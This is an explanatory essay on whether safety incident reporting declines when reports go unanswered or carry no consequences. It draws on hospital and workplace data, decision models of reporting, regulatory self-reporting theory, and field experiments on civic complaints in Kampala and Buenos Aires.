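# What happens to safety reporting when reported incidents carry no consequences

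## What safety reports are for, and what "no consequences" means

Safety reporting means telling someone about an accident, a close call or a broken safety rule so that they can find the cause and remove it. Hospitals, airlines, factories and drug makers depend on it because the people in charge cannot watch everything. An incident report describes an event in which a system or activity caused harm or broke a safety rule. A near-miss report describes an event that could have caused harm but did not.

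Luck can determine whether a mistake harms a patient. The World Health Organization's technical report *Patient Safety Incident Reporting and Learning Systems* (2020) gives the example of a unit of blood connected to the wrong patient's line. The patient is unharmed if a colleague notices before the blood starts to flow, or if the blood flows but happens to be compatible. If it is incompatible, the patient may die. The argument for collecting near misses is that the mistake is the same each time, so investigators can learn from them much of what they would learn from a death.

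Definitions of "near miss" vary a little. WHO uses the term only for events that never reached the patient, and uses "no harm incident" for those that reached the patient but caused no harm, like the transfusion. According to OSHwiki, the international workplace standard ISO 45001 treats a near miss as one kind of incident. Some organisations also want reports of hazards before anything has happened. University of Utah Health, for example, teaches its staff with the case of a medical assistant who reported unsteady chairs in a clinic. These differences matter little unless someone compares counts from systems that define their terms differently.

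### Who reports, and to whom

In England, hospital staff usually enter reports into their hospital's own software, which sends them to a national database. Patients and the public can also submit reports to the database. NHS England's *Patient Safety Event Data Quarterly Publication* (2026) counted 804,069 incidents for January to March 2026.

The bodies that receive reports have very different powers. An employer can fix the hazard, but can also fire the reporter. A regulator can inspect and fine. An independent body may be able to do neither, sometimes by design. For example, NASA runs the American aviation reporting system because pilots were reluctant to report incidents to their own regulator, according to the Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* (2000), a founding document of the modern patient-safety movement.

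Firms also file reports, mostly about themselves. British employers must report deaths and certain injuries at work under regulations known as RIDDOR, according to *Data sources* by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. Drug manufacturers must report suspected side effects to the US Food and Drug Administration. At the time of the Institute of Medicine's study, the agency received roughly 235,000 reports a year, nine in ten of them from manufacturers. Recent laws on AI incidents also require developers to report.

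Under this kind of self-reporting, a firm holds the evidence, makes the first judgement about whether an event crosses the reporting threshold (the level of harm or risk above which the law requires a report), and may be penalised for what it discloses. It also relies on its staff to report incidents internally, because a factory manager cannot tell the regulator about an injury that the worker never mentioned.

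The Institute of Medicine separated mandatory from voluntary reporting by purpose. Mandatory systems are meant to hold organisations to account. Organisations report deaths and serious injuries to an authority that can investigate and impose fines. Voluntary systems are meant for learning. They concentrate on near misses and minor harm, often take reports directly from frontline staff, and keep them confidential. The Institute's committee wanted both, under separate management, because it is hard for one system to do both jobs. WHO explains that staff may become too apprehensive to file reports when an organisation uses them mainly for accountability.

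The distinction is less clear in real systems. British law requires employers to report some events that hurt nobody. According to HSE's *Dangerous occurrences*, if the radioactive source in an industrial radiography machine fails to return to its shield, the employer must report it even if nobody received a dose. Reporting to the English patient-safety database is largely voluntary, but hospitals can use it to meet their legal duty to report deaths and severe harm. American workplace law has a third arrangement, in which employers keep their own injury log and show it to inspectors.

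A legal duty to report does not produce reports by itself. The Institute of Medicine cited experts who regard all reporting as voluntary in practice, since people can evade a mandate. Colorado's mandatory hospital programme received 17 reports in its first two years, though the state's hospitals had surely harmed more people than that. Ten years later it received more than 1,000. New York's programme received about 20,000 a year.

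### Four meanings of "no consequences"

People who complain that a report had no consequences may mean that nobody told the reporter what came of it, that nobody fixed the hazard, or that nobody penalised the organisation at fault. The phrase can also be praise for a reporting system, in which case it usually means that nobody punished the reporter.

*Incident Reporting* (Nuckols, 2011) briefly mentions the hazard of two pre-filled syringes from the same manufacturer that staff easily confuse. Suppose one holds saline and the other a blood thinner. At four in the morning, a nurse picks up the wrong one, reads the label just in time and puts it back. Nobody sees the mistake, but she files a near-miss report.

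If a hospital worker can report a mistake without getting a warning on her file, she has little to lose by reporting the next one. If the hospital punishes her for a mistake only she knew about, it can expect her not to report another. Reporter protection, which can take the form of confidentiality, immunity or a ban on retaliation, encourages reporting by preventing such punishment.

If she never hears back, she cannot know that her report led the pharmacy to change supplier, even if it did so that same week. Nuckols writes that some nurses call this stage of the process a "black hole". Feedback means telling her what the hospital did with the report, including the reason if it did nothing. Giving a reason for doing nothing takes little effort and is easy to overlook. A two-line message explaining that no other supplier makes the drug in that dose would at least show her that someone read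 the form.

The hospital could also reply courteously but leave the syringes in the same drawer. She would then have feedback without corrective action. A corrective action is a change to equipment, procedure, staffing or design that removes or reduces the hazard. She will see the same drawer on every shift, and may reasonably conclude that reporting is a formality. The strength of the fix also matters. Nuckols notes that human-factors specialists put more trust in changes to equipment, surroundings and staffing than in new policies or training. By that standard, an email reminding nurses to read labels is a weak fix.

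Finally, suppose a patient gets the wrong drug after the hospital ignored six reports about those syringes. If no regulator inspects the hospital, fines it or publishes anything about it, its managers have one less reason to act on the seventh report. The Institute of Medicine counted the threat of penalties and public exposure among the main purposes of mandatory reporting, because that threat gives organisations an incentive to improve.

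Penalties for organisations are the trickiest of the four because their effect on reporting depends on the conduct they punish. Fining the hospital for the injury itself gives it a motive to hide the injury, while fining it for hiding the injury, or for failing to act on six warnings, gives it a motive to report and to act. So "no penalty for the organisation" could increase or decrease reporting.

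A hospital can protect the nurse from blame, write to her and move the syringes in the same week. The phrase "no-blame reporting" can lead people to think that protecting her means leaving the drawer as it is. WHO asks for roughly the combination of all three. It says staff will report if they are protected from blame, take part in the follow-up (whatever the receiving body does after a report) and can also see risks to patients fall.

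How much each part contributes is less certain. In 2000 the Institute of Medicine described the idea that feedback affects how many people take part as a common belief rather than a measured effect. It also warned that reporting without analysis or follow-up "may even be counterproductive", since people come to see it as a waste of resources. The likely mechanism is perceived futility, the belief that a report will change nothing. PSNet's *Reporting Patient Safety Events* (2019), a primer from the US government's healthcare research agency, lists missing feedback among the barriers that doctors and other health staff commonly cite, but the reasons people give are weaker evidence than a change in what they do.

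### Why a falling count is hard to read

Counting reports isn't enough to show whether silence discourages reporting. The count equals the number of reportable events multiplied by completeness, the share of those events that anyone reported. If a factory's safety gets worse while its workers lose faith in the reporting system, the count could stay the same.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reportable events | 100 | 120 |
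| Completeness | 60% | 40% |
| Reports | 60 | 48 |
| Events nobody reported | 40 | 72 |

Events rose by a fifth while reports fell by a fifth, so a manager who sees only the reports will think safety has improved. The count can also hide a real improvement. If events had fallen to 80 after year 1 and completeness had risen to 75%, there would still be 60 reports, and the factory would appear unchanged. If ignored reports reduce completeness, the count falls, which looks like success and gives managers even less reason to follow up.

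Something a little like this may be happening in Britain. Employers reported 59,219 non-fatal injuries to employees in 2024/25, according to HSE, and 58,298 in 2025/26, according to *Workplace injuries and ill health cost Great Britain £24.6bn a year* (Ingham, 2026), a fall of about 1.6%. Over the same two years, the estimate from a household survey, in which workers describe their own injuries, rose from 680,000 to 688,000. The levels are not comparable, because the survey covers every injury while the law mostly requires employers to report serious ones. The rise of 8,000 could easily be sampling noise, but the survey gives no sign of a fall matching the one in employers' reports.

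Over the longer term, HSE also describes a downward trend in the rate that employers report, while the rate that workers report was about the same in the three years to 2024/25 as in 2018/19. HSE estimates that employers report only about half of the non-fatal injuries they are legally required to report.

Private employers in the United States reported fewer injuries and illnesses for 2025 than for any year since 2003, according to Claims Journal's *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries, Illnesses Fell to Lowest Level Since 2003* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Private industry nonfatal workplace injuries and illness down in 2025* describes this as the third consecutive yearly fall. Work may well have become safer, but employers may also have recorded a smaller share of injuries and illnesses, and the count can't show which without a second source to compare it with.

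Changes to reporting rules also affect the number of reports. In April 2012 Britain raised its threshold for reportable injuries from more than three days off work to more than seven. An employer with a run of five-day injuries no longer had to report them, even if it had done nothing to prevent them.

Comparisons between organisations have the same weakness. Recording rates in England's acute hospital trusts ranged from 9 to 124 incidents per 1,000 bed days in early 2026. The trust with the highest rate is very unlikely to be fourteen times as dangerous as the one with the lowest. NHS England warns readers against that inference because a low rate may reflect under-recording and a high rate may reflect an open culture. PSNet observes that some institutions celebrate a rise in reports while others celebrate a fall.

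One partial remedy, which As'ad (2026) describes in *Near Miss Reporting and Organizational Learning in Health Care*, is to compare near-miss reports with harm data. If near-miss reports rise while harm falls, staff are probably catching more mistakes and talking about them. If both fall, the hospital should suspect that staff have stopped reporting, and should check the harm data for gaps and survey staff before concluding that care is safer. As'ad based this framework on existing literature and illustrated it with invented numbers, so it offers things to check rather than findings, but the advice to look for a second source is sound.

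### What makes reports good

The number of reports is a poor target, because many hospital reports describe the same few kinds of event. Nuckols argues that hospitals have put too much effort into collecting more. The quality of reporting consists of completeness, detail, timeliness and the mix of events that people report. If reports get no response, any of these could suffer, though not necessarily all at once.

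A report needs detail to be usable. A tick-box can record a problem with a syringe, but only a written account will show that two syringes look alike. In a study of two hospitals that Nuckols describes, a third of the written accounts contained too little information to judge whether the event was preventable or what had contributed to it. A nurse who expects nobody to read the form has little reason to write more than one line, and a count of reports would not show the missing detail.

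Timeliness is the gap between the event and the report. In England the median gap is now zero days, down from 20 days under the previous national system in the year to March 2022. The gap shrank because software now sends records immediately, whereas hospitals used to extract and upload them by hand. The improvement is welcome, but it doesn't show whether staff trust the system more.

The mix of reports is the easiest part to overlook. Of the English incidents with a recorded degree of physical harm in early 2026, 94.2% involved low harm or none, which is roughly what a system for early warnings should collect. If staff reported only serious injuries, the total would collapse and most of the early warnings would be lost. The mix also depends on who reports. Nurses file 50–80% of American hospital reports and doctors 1–3%, according to Nuckols, although 94% of the adverse events in one landmark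 study involved doctors' care. The reports therefore include many falls and medication errors but few missed diagnoses. General practice barely appears in the English data, since only 9.2% of GP practices recorded any incident in the quarter.

A single count of reports can hide a lot, so researchers have studied the effect of leaving reports unanswered in several ways. Experiments and reporting logs can show whether people report again after an answer, but not how many incidents they left unreported. Surveys and interviews collect the reasons staff give for not reporting, though people are unreliable judges of their own motives. Audits that compare reports with medical or injury records directly measure how complete reporting is, but usually don't establish why incidents went unreported. Studies of environmental enforcement cover firms with money at stake, which may weigh the decision to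 report differently from a nurse. Official inquiries can trace a disaster back to an ignored warning, though they seldom examine ignored warnings that led to nothing. A survey in which staff blame missing feedback is therefore much more convincing if a log also shows reports rising once answers begin, and an audit confirms that the extra reports did not come from extra accidents.

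## Theory: why unanswered reports should reduce reporting

A nurse who notices two look-alike syringes has to decide whether a report is worth her while. In the simplest model of that decision, she reports when

*pB* + *d* > *c*

Here *p* is her estimate of the chance that her report will get the hazard corrected, which falls if the hospital never answers reports. *B* is what the correction is worth to her. The term *d* is the value she puts on reporting whatever comes of it, perhaps because she thinks a good nurse should report. The burden of reporting, *c*, covers the risk of trouble for herself and the time the form takes, so a shorter form lowers it.

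The formula comes from the study of elections. One vote almost never decides the result, so voting usually takes more effort than the expected benefit justifies. To explain why people vote anyway, Riker and Ordeshook (1968), in *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting*, added a term for citizen duty. Sjoberg, Mellon and Peixoto, in *The Effect of Bureaucratic Responsiveness on Citizen Participation*, later adapted the formula to reports of potholes and broken streetlights. Their "calculus of participation" is *R* = *P* × *B* − *C*, where *R* is the net reward for taking part, and it leaves duty out. Duty matters less in their setting because a single report can get a pothole filled, and the person who sent it can check. They also let *P* change with experience. On FixMyStreet, the British website they studied, people whose first problem got fixed were 57% more likely to report a second.

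A formula for incident reporting needs the duty term, since nurses and pilots have professional obligations that people who report potholes don't. But the term could make the formula impossible to disprove. If a nurse is still filing after fifty unanswered reports, anyone can say that her *d* must be high. Critics made the same complaint about voting. Ordeshook replied, in a 2006 commentary on the original article, that nobody calls it a tautology to say that people go to restaurants because they are hungry. That is fair, but we can tell whether people are hungry without watching them go to restaurants. Duty belongs in the formula only if it makes a prediction of its own, which is that someone who reports purely from duty should carry on at the same rate whether or not anyone answers.

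Employees probably don't make this calculation consciously. *Understanding incident reporting* (MacKenzie, 2015), a master's thesis on workplaces in New Zealand, describes a similar process in which employees weigh each good and bad outcome by its probability and importance, possibly without being aware of it.

### A worked decline

Suppose the nurse is new and has no strong opinion of the hospital. A standard way to represent this is to start her belief at a Beta(2,2) distribution, which amounts to treating her as if she had already seen four reports, two of which led to a correction. Her *p* therefore starts at 2/4, or 50%. Every unanswered report counts as one more failure, so after *n* of them

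*p* = 2 / (4 + *n*)

Let the burden of a report be 3, in the same arbitrary units as *B* and *d*. The table shows what she expects to get from her next report.

| Unanswered reports so far | *p* | *B* = 10, *d* = 0 | *B* = 10, *d* = 1 | *B* = 40, *d* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.0 | 6.0 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 33% | 3.3 | 4.3 | 13.3 |
| 3 | 29% | 2.9 | 3.9 | 11.4 |
| 6 | 20% | 2.0 | 3.0 | 8.0 |
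| 7 | 18% | 1.8 | 2.8 | 7.3 |
| 22 | 8% | 0.8 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| 23 | 7% | 0.7 | 1.7 | 3.0 (just under) |

With *B* = 10 and no sense of duty, she stops after three unanswered reports. If the correction is worth more to her (*B* = 40), she stops after 23. A small sense of duty (*d* = 1) also keeps her reporting for longer. With *B* = 10, she is then indifferent after six unanswered reports, and if she reports when indifferent, she files a seventh and stops. If *d* is larger than 3, she never stops.

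These numbers are invented, so they can't predict how many reports a real nurse would file before giving up. The results also depend on how much experience the nurse starts with. A veteran who has seen forty reports, half of them acted on, also begins at 50%, but her belief moves so slowly that she would stop after 27 unanswered reports, compared with three for the newcomer. The burden of filing matters a lot too. If a better form cut *c* in half, the newcomer would stop after ten unanswered reports.

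The nurse counts a report as a failure if she sees nothing happen afterward, so a fix that nobody tells her about lowers her *p* as much as no fix at all.

Her *p* can also fall for reasons unrelated to being ignored. It is the chance that *her* report makes the difference, and if everyone on the ward knows about the syringes, she may assume that somebody else has reported them. Sjoberg and colleagues note this free-rider problem in pothole reporting, and one study that MacKenzie reviews found that employees were less inclined to report a problem when they thought the safety staff already knew.

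### Who stops, and what they stop reporting

Nurses should stop reporting near misses before they stop reporting serious events. If preventing a repeat of a near miss is worth 10 to the nurse and preventing a repeat of a serious injury is worth 40, she reports only serious injuries between her third and 23rd unanswered reports. If nine in ten of the events she sees are near misses, she then files 90% fewer reports.

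Several studies that MacKenzie reviews give this some support. They found that staff considered harmless errors not worth reporting. MacKenzie suggests that employees may decide which events to report by whether a report would make a difference. But staff might think this on their first day, before any of their reports have been ignored. To attribute the lack of near-miss reports to a lack of response, a researcher would need to see those reports decline over time in a workplace where reports go unanswered, but not in a similar workplace where reports are answered.

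The people who keep reporting should be the dutiful ones. Suppose that a hundred nurses have *B* = 10, and that sixty of them have no sense of duty, thirty have *d* = 1 and ten have *d* above 3. If nobody answers their reports, the first sixty stop after three reports each and the next thirty after seven. The last ten continue, so the number of reporters stops falling, and a manager might conclude that reporting has stabilised. A researcher who then tested whether feedback affects reporting would find no effect, because everybody who cared about feedback has already stopped.

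People who have stopped reporting also no longer find out whether the hospital has improved. Psychologists call this the hot stove effect. People repeat what turned out well and avoid what turned out badly, so they correct their over-optimistic beliefs but not their over-pessimistic ones. Suppose the hospital visibly acts on half of all reports. One newcomer in eight will see action on all of her first three and put the chance of action at 71%, but she will keep reporting, and experience will bring her estimate down. Another one in eight will see no action on her first three, put the chance at 29% and stop reporting, so her estimate will stay too low.

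*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) proves that the bias persists even if people try less often instead of quitting. In one example, a learner samples something whose true average payoff is zero. She tries it twice, then ten more times if the results were good or once more if they were bad. Her final average is negative about 59% of the time. Perfectly rational learners' errors cancel out on average, but under the proof's assumptions most of these learners still end up more pessimistic than they began, offset by a minority of optimists.

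All this assumes that the nurse learns only from her own reports. In practice she has colleagues, and they talk.

### When a whole workplace goes quiet

Morrison and Milliken (2000), in *Organizational silence*, asked why nearly all employees in some organisations keep their concerns to themselves. They attributed this to a climate of silence rather than to individual timidity. In such a climate, employees share a belief that speaking up is dangerous, pointless or both.

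Morrison and Milliken trace employees' silence to managers. In *Sounds of Silence*, a shorter version of their argument, they point out that people dislike criticism and find it especially threatening from subordinates. Many managers also assume, usually without saying so, that employees are self-interested, that the people at the top know best, and that disagreement is a sign of an unhealthy organisation. These managers keep decisions to themselves, create few channels for bad news, and dismiss it when it reaches them anyway. Employees conclude that there is little point in speaking up, and managers may then mistake their silence for agreement.

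Employees spread the belief by talking to each other. Morrison and Milliken argue that if management ignores a few employees' comments on a new policy, people may decide that it ignores everybody, even where that is false. They expect this to happen most readily where staff are similar to one another, stay for years and depend on each other's work, which fairly describes many hospital wards.

In the worked example, nurses can stop reporting sooner if they talk to each other. Suppose five new nurses each file one report and get no response. If each counts only her own experience, *p* falls to 2/5, a report is worth 4, which is above the 3 needed to justify filing, and all five keep reporting. If they tell each other what happened, each knows of five failures. Their *p* falls to 2/9, a report is worth 2.2, and all five stop, although none has filed more than once. If a nurse hears about the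 same unanswered report from three people and counts it three times, she becomes more pessimistic than the facts warrant.

Talk can also keep people reporting. If the hospital had acted on one of those five reports and everybody knew about it, *p* would be 3/9 and all five would keep reporting. This is a reason to tell the whole ward about a correction, not only the nurse who asked for it.

By the same arithmetic, a nurse who quit reporting after three unanswered reports should start again as soon as she sees one success, since her *p* would rise from 2/7 to 3/8. I doubt many managers would find it that easy to get her reporting again. Morrison and Milliken think it is extremely hard to restore people's faith in a system they have come to distrust, and they expect cynicism when management suddenly asks for honest feedback. One remedy they suggest is bringing in new top managers. If they are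 right, the decline is easier to cause than to reverse, and the simple model makes recovery look too easy.

Researchers have tested parts of their theory more than the whole. In *Silence in Organizations*, a review of the field, Knoll (2021) observes that later work mostly studied individuals and teams, so the proposed chain from managers' beliefs to company-wide silence still needed testing two decades later.

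### Fear and futility

A nurse may say nothing because she is frightened or because she has given up. Pinder and Harlos, organisational researchers who studied abuse in the Canadian military, called the silence of frightened people "quiescent" and that of resigned people "acquiescent". Knoll describes the frightened as tense and the resigned as despairing. Other people keep quiet to protect a colleague or to avoid extra work.

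In the formula, fear raises *c* and futility lowers *p*, so they call for different remedies. Suppose a hospital promises immunity to anyone who reports, and this lowers the nurse's *c* from 3 to 2. If she had stopped after three unanswered reports, she would start again, because a report is worth 2.9 to her. But if the hospital still did nothing with her reports, she would stop for good after four more, or seven in total. Answering reports, meanwhile, does little to encourage a nurse who expects to lose her job for making one.

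Which events go unreported should also depend on whether nurses are afraid to report or think reporting is pointless. A nurse who sees no point in reporting will drop trivial events first and keep reporting serious ones. A nurse who is afraid may do nearly the reverse, reporting a broken bed rail but hiding an overdose she gave by mistake. Looking at which events are missing could therefore help a hospital work out why, although a near miss that was the nurse's own fault would be missing in either case.

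*Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, 2021) found, using a meta-analysis and a six-month panel study of employees, that how much people spoke up was only weakly related to how much they held back (a correlation of −0.15). The same person can do plenty of both, like the nurse with the bed rail and the overdose, so the formula is too simple in treating silence as just the absence of a report. Employees' belief that they could make an impact was more closely related to speaking up, while psychological safety, the sense that it is safe to take a risk at work, was more closely related to holding back.

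This kind of study can't establish causation, but if those relationships are causal, answering reports would mainly lead people to volunteer more of them, and protecting reporters would mainly lead people to disclose what they had been hiding. A hospital that only answered reports might receive more of them and still not hear about the overdose.

### The firm's decision

A chemical company that has had a spill faces a colder calculation, because telling the regulator may cost it a fine. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out when it should come forward. If it reports, it pays a penalty *r* and the regulator leaves it alone. If it keeps quiet, there is a chance *q* that an inspector finds out, in which case it pays a larger penalty *s*. It reports when

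*r* ≤ *qs*

With a 5% chance of detection and a $1 million penalty, silence costs the company $50,000 on average, so it will report as long as the penalty for reporting is $50,000 or less. If the regulator loses inspectors and the chance of detection falls to 1%, silence costs only $10,000 on average. A company facing a $50,000 penalty for reporting is then better off staying silent, even though the law hasn't changed.

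A lower penalty for companies that report their own spills need not encourage spills. Suppose 100 of 1,000 companies have a spill each year. A regulator that gets no reports and inspects 5% of companies makes 50 inspections, catches about five of the spills and collects about $5 million in penalties. If it instead charges companies $50,000 for a spill they report themselves, all 100 come forward and it collects the same $5 million. It then needs only 45 inspections to cover 5% of the other 900 companies. A company deciding whether to cut back on maintenance faces the same expected penalty as before, but the regulator learns of 100 spills instead of five, perhaps early enough to limit the damage.

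When this works perfectly, the 45 inspections find nothing, but they are still needed. If the regulator cancelled them, *q* would fall to zero and no company would have a financial reason to pay even a small penalty. Kaplow and Shavell prove that in their model the optimal probability of inspection is always above zero.

Kaplow and Shavell give three reasons why firms often keep quiet. The discount for reporting may be too small. Some firms underestimate the chance or size of the penalty, or don't know that they have broken a rule. Others know that their own chance of getting caught is unusually low. To make reporting worthwhile, the regulator has to cut the penalty by a fraction of at least 1 − *q*, where *q* is the chance of detection, so at a 5% chance the discount must be at least 95%. Halving the penalty persuades only firms that expect to get caught at least half the time. Kaplow and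 Shavell thought that actual discounts were often modest even where punishment was far from certain.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar calculation for a firm deciding whether to comply with a data-protection law. Not complying saves 100 million rupees a year but risks 3.5 billion in fines and lost reputation. If there is a 15% chance that a breach occurs and the regulator catches and punishes it, the expected loss is 525 million rupees. Compliance pays as long as that chance is above about 2.9%. The figures are illustrative, but when the fine is already that large, raising it matters less than whether the regulator can catch violators.

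If a regulator penalises neither reporting nor concealment, a firm has no reason to report except duty, and even the cost of a few hours of a lawyer's time could deter it.

### Rival predictions

The best argument that duty could sustain reporting without any answers is that millions of people vote although each has almost no chance of changing the result. Yet even voters seem to care somewhat about making a difference, since turnout tends to be higher in close elections. As Sjoberg and colleagues acknowledge, close elections also get more campaigning and press coverage, which could explain the higher turnout. Some reporting would probably continue out of duty alone, and the disagreement is about how much.

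When a nurse fears losing her job over a report, that fear deters her more than the prospect of wasting a few minutes on a form nobody answers. But she may feel that fear rarely, while she might conclude that reporting is useless every time she sees that the problem she reported hasn't been fixed. SIOP, the American professional society for organisational psychologists, mentions some evidence that apathy is more common than fear.

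Theorists disagree most sharply about penalties for firms. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, a higher penalty for concealment produces more reports. Jennifer Arlen, a law professor at New York University, argued in 1994 that corporate criminal liability could backfire. She explains in Corporate Crime Reporter's *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Corporate Crime and Prosecutorial Discretion* that strict liability, under which a company is liable for its employees' crimes whatever the company itself does, won't induce it to report them. For example, if the fine is $1 million whether or not the firm comes forward, and the chance of detection is 5%, reporting costs $950,000 more on average than staying silent, and doubling the fine doubles that difference.

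A firm also has to find a violation before it can report one, and searching for violations creates evidence. Hamdani and Klement argue that harsh penalties on professional firms can discourage them from monitoring their own people at all. Kaplow and Shavell's position is compatible with Arlen's, because they assume that the regulator keeps the penalty for reported violations low, and Arlen describes what happens when it doesn't. Researchers who find fewer reports after a rise in penalties therefore need to specify whether the penalty rose for reported violations or for unreported ones.

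These theories predict different things:

- If futility drives silence, people report less after going unanswered and more once they see corrections, and near misses vanish first.
- If duty alone sustains reporting, answers make no difference to anybody's rate.
- Where fear matters more, confidentiality or immunity raises reporting even when nobody answers, and the missing reports are mostly those that would get someone blamed.
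- On Kaplow and Shavell's account, firms report more when inspections become more frequent or the penalty for concealment rises, and less when the penalty for reporting rises.
- If tougher penalties backfire, firms disclose less after a rise in fines that also hits those who come forward, and they do less checking of their own.

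## Experiments and reporting logs: what people do after a report is answered or ignored

The most direct way to test whether silence discourages reporting is to choose at random whose reports are answered and whose are ignored. Random choice matters because a hospital that answers its staff is probably better run in other ways too, and any of those could explain why its staff report more. Few hospitals would agree to ignore half of their safety reports for an experiment. The two clearest experiments come from city governments that wanted residents to report rubbish and broken pavements.

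### Rubbish in Kampala

Private contractors collect the rubbish in Kampala, Uganda, and the city authority struggled to find out which places they were skipping. For *Escaping the Disengagement Dilemma* (2019), Buntaine, Nielson and Skaggs worked with the authority to recruit residents who would answer its questions by free text message. In November 2015 they signed up about a thousand people from 90 neighbourhoods and sent them seventeen questions over seven weeks. In June 2016 they recruited another 1,905 people from 97 other neighbourhoods, and that summer both groups received fifteen questions over eight weeks. The only reward for answering was entry to a weekly lottery for about $10 of phone credit.

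In the second round, the researchers randomly chose which neighbourhoods would get a response. Reporters there received two to five extra texts a week saying that the city's waste unit had their reports and was using them to plan its work. After a month, they also got a phone call with the same message. The city drew up a clean-up plan for each of these neighbourhoods and, as far as the researchers could tell, carried it out. Reporters elsewhere got the same questions but no replies, and the city did not see their reports until after the eight weeks.

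The response made much more difference to the people who had joined earlier:

| | Joined November 2015 | Joined June 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Sent at least one usable report, without a response | 17.5% | 34.4% |
| Sent at least one usable report, with a response | 26.7% | 38.8% |
| Relative increase | 53% | 13% |
| Extra usable reports per person | 0.71 (79% more) | No clear effect |

Across both groups, the response added 0.36 reports per person over fifteen questions. Most people never sent a usable report with or without the response, so the effect is large only relative to how little people reported without it.

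The gap between answered and ignored reporters was widest towards the end of the eight weeks, which fits the idea that people learn from experience. In the last two weeks, the earlier recruits sent 78% more reports if the city was responding. But those without a response sent only 0.07 reports each in that period, so the difference was about one report for every twenty people.

Buntaine and colleagues think the earlier recruits reacted more because they had had more time to form a view of the city. They had already answered questions for seven weeks in a round without such a programme of replies, while the newcomers had little experience of silence to discourage them. If the researchers are right, this is mildly encouraging evidence that reporting can recover, because people who had gone weeks without replies still reported more once replies came. But the researchers assigned only the responses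 by lot, not when people joined, so the two groups may have reacted differently for other reasons.

The researchers also tried to increase reporting by asking residents or local leaders in some neighbourhoods to nominate someone trustworthy as a reporter, and by arranging for local leaders in others to announce the reporters' names at a public meeting. Neither clearly increased reporting. In the first round, people nominated by their neighbours sent an average of 0.52 reports each, compared with 0.43 for people the researchers had approached in the street, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The test of the announcements was weak because only 38% of the leaders the researchers later reached had made them.

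Because the response combined messages with clean-ups, nobody can tell which mattered. The researchers expected neither to work alone. Residents might not believe the messages if the streets stayed dirty, and without the messages they might not connect cleaner streets with their own reports. The extra texts could also have worked simply as reminders. That is less likely, because the results barely changed when the researchers left out every report that arrived after the weekly messages. It remains possible, because a text at the end of one week could keep the project in residents' minds the next.

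Responding to people also increased unusable reports by a larger proportion than usable ones, so the city needed more staff time to sort through them all. Five weeks after the experiment ended, the researchers reached 1,584 of the reporters by phone. Those who had received a response trusted the government no more than the others did, and were no more likely to volunteer for a new reporting scheme. A hospital that answers reports about medicines should probably not expect this to make its staff more likely to report staffing problems.

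### Pavements in Buenos Aires

The government of Buenos Aires did not have enough money to deal with every complaint about broken pavements. In *Broken Cities*, Trucco (2017) took 1,096 unresolved complaints, each from a different person and block, and randomly chose which ones the city would deal with first. Between September 2015 and January 2016, the city set out to repair 509 pavements and left the other 587 for later. It completed 91% of the repairs it had promised. Trucco then counted new complaints about other problems on the same blocks and the adjoining ones.

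Complaints rose by about 20% in the month after repairs began. Trucco estimates that starting repairs on all 1,096 blocks would have raised the next month's complaints from 2,383 to 2,922, or about one extra complaint for every two repairs. The increase was in complaints about pavements and trees, which the city was slowest to fix, and it was gone by the second month. Complaints did not then fall below normal, so residents were not just making complaints sooner that they would have made anyway.

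Residents whose complaints the city had dealt with complained more about faults in the repair, but did not ask for more work elsewhere. The extra complaints came from other people, and most came from people who had not complained since at least January 2013.

That result fits poorly with the simplest version of the theory, in which each person learns from what happened to her own reports, and much better with the version in which people learn from their neighbours. But the original complainants might not have reacted for other reasons. They already thought complaining was worth the trouble, and they may have had nothing else to complain about. They had also waited 270 days on average, so the repair was weak evidence that the city was responsive. Trucco found that the longer the original complaint had waited, the less complaints rose after the repair. Where the wait was more than eight months,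 she could not detect an effect.

Trucco used older city records covering 22,315 blocks to check whether the sight of workmen had simply reminded people of other broken things. Complaints rose only after repairs that residents or their local representatives had asked for. They did not rise after repairs that city officials had ordered on their own initiative, or after work by gas, water and electricity companies, which also dig up pavements in Buenos Aires but use their own uniforms and barriers. It isn't clear how neighbours could tell which repairs had been requested, though presumably the people who had complained talked about it. This evidence is weaker than the main experiment's because the repairs were not assigned at random.

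Trucco also has a model that could explain why the effect was so brief. Residents complain if the value of a repair, multiplied by the chance that the city will act, exceeds the trouble of complaining, so more of them complain when the city is more likely to act. The city loses support from everyone whose complaint it ignores, so it is also more likely to act when more residents complain. The result can be a stable state with many complaints and a responsive city, or one with few complaints and little response. A single repair raises the chance of action for a while, but then both that chance and the share of residents who complain return to their earlier levels. Only a change big enough to carry the neighbourhood past the tipping point between the two states would last. A hospital manager who receives few reports has a similar problem, because it is hard to justify hiring somebody to answer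 them.

### Hospital trials and the effect of attention

The nearest hospital equivalent is a South Australian study by Evans, Smith and colleagues (2007), *Evaluation of an intervention aimed at improving voluntary incident reporting*. It compared ten hospital units that received a package of changes with ten that did not. Staff had said they feared discipline, lacked time and never heard back, so the package addressed all three problems. A one-page form replaced a three-page one, and staff could also report by phone at any hour. Reports went first to a patient safety manager, because some nurses' line managers had used reports against staff. The researchers also ran training sessions, sent out newsletters about investigations and presented results at staff meetings.

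Over 40 weeks, reporting on inpatient wards rose by 60 more reports per 10,000 bed days than in the comparison units. In emergency departments it rose by about 40 per 10,000 attendances, and in intensive care it did not improve. The mix of reports also broadened. Patient falls, which staff already report often, fell from 36% of reports to 24%, even though the number of reported falls doubled.

It is unclear how much of this increase came from feedback. Staff filed 1,275 reports but got personal replies only about serious incidents, of which there were 131. For the rest, they got summaries. Evans and colleagues found that three units with at least three feedback sessions for doctors produced more doctors' reports than the other seven combined. But the sessions depended on doctors attending, so keen doctors could explain both the sessions and the reports. The researchers also had trouble recruiting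 units in the city hospitals and could not assign those units at random. Reports from the comparison group's medical and surgical units doubled over the same period, perhaps because of statewide training. Without that group, the researchers would have attributed the whole increase to their package.

The training in the package raises another possibility, that reporting fades because people forget about it. A hospital launches a new system with posters and briefings, and staff report enthusiastically for a few months before turning their attention to other things. The number of reports would fall in the same way if staff had lost faith in the system.

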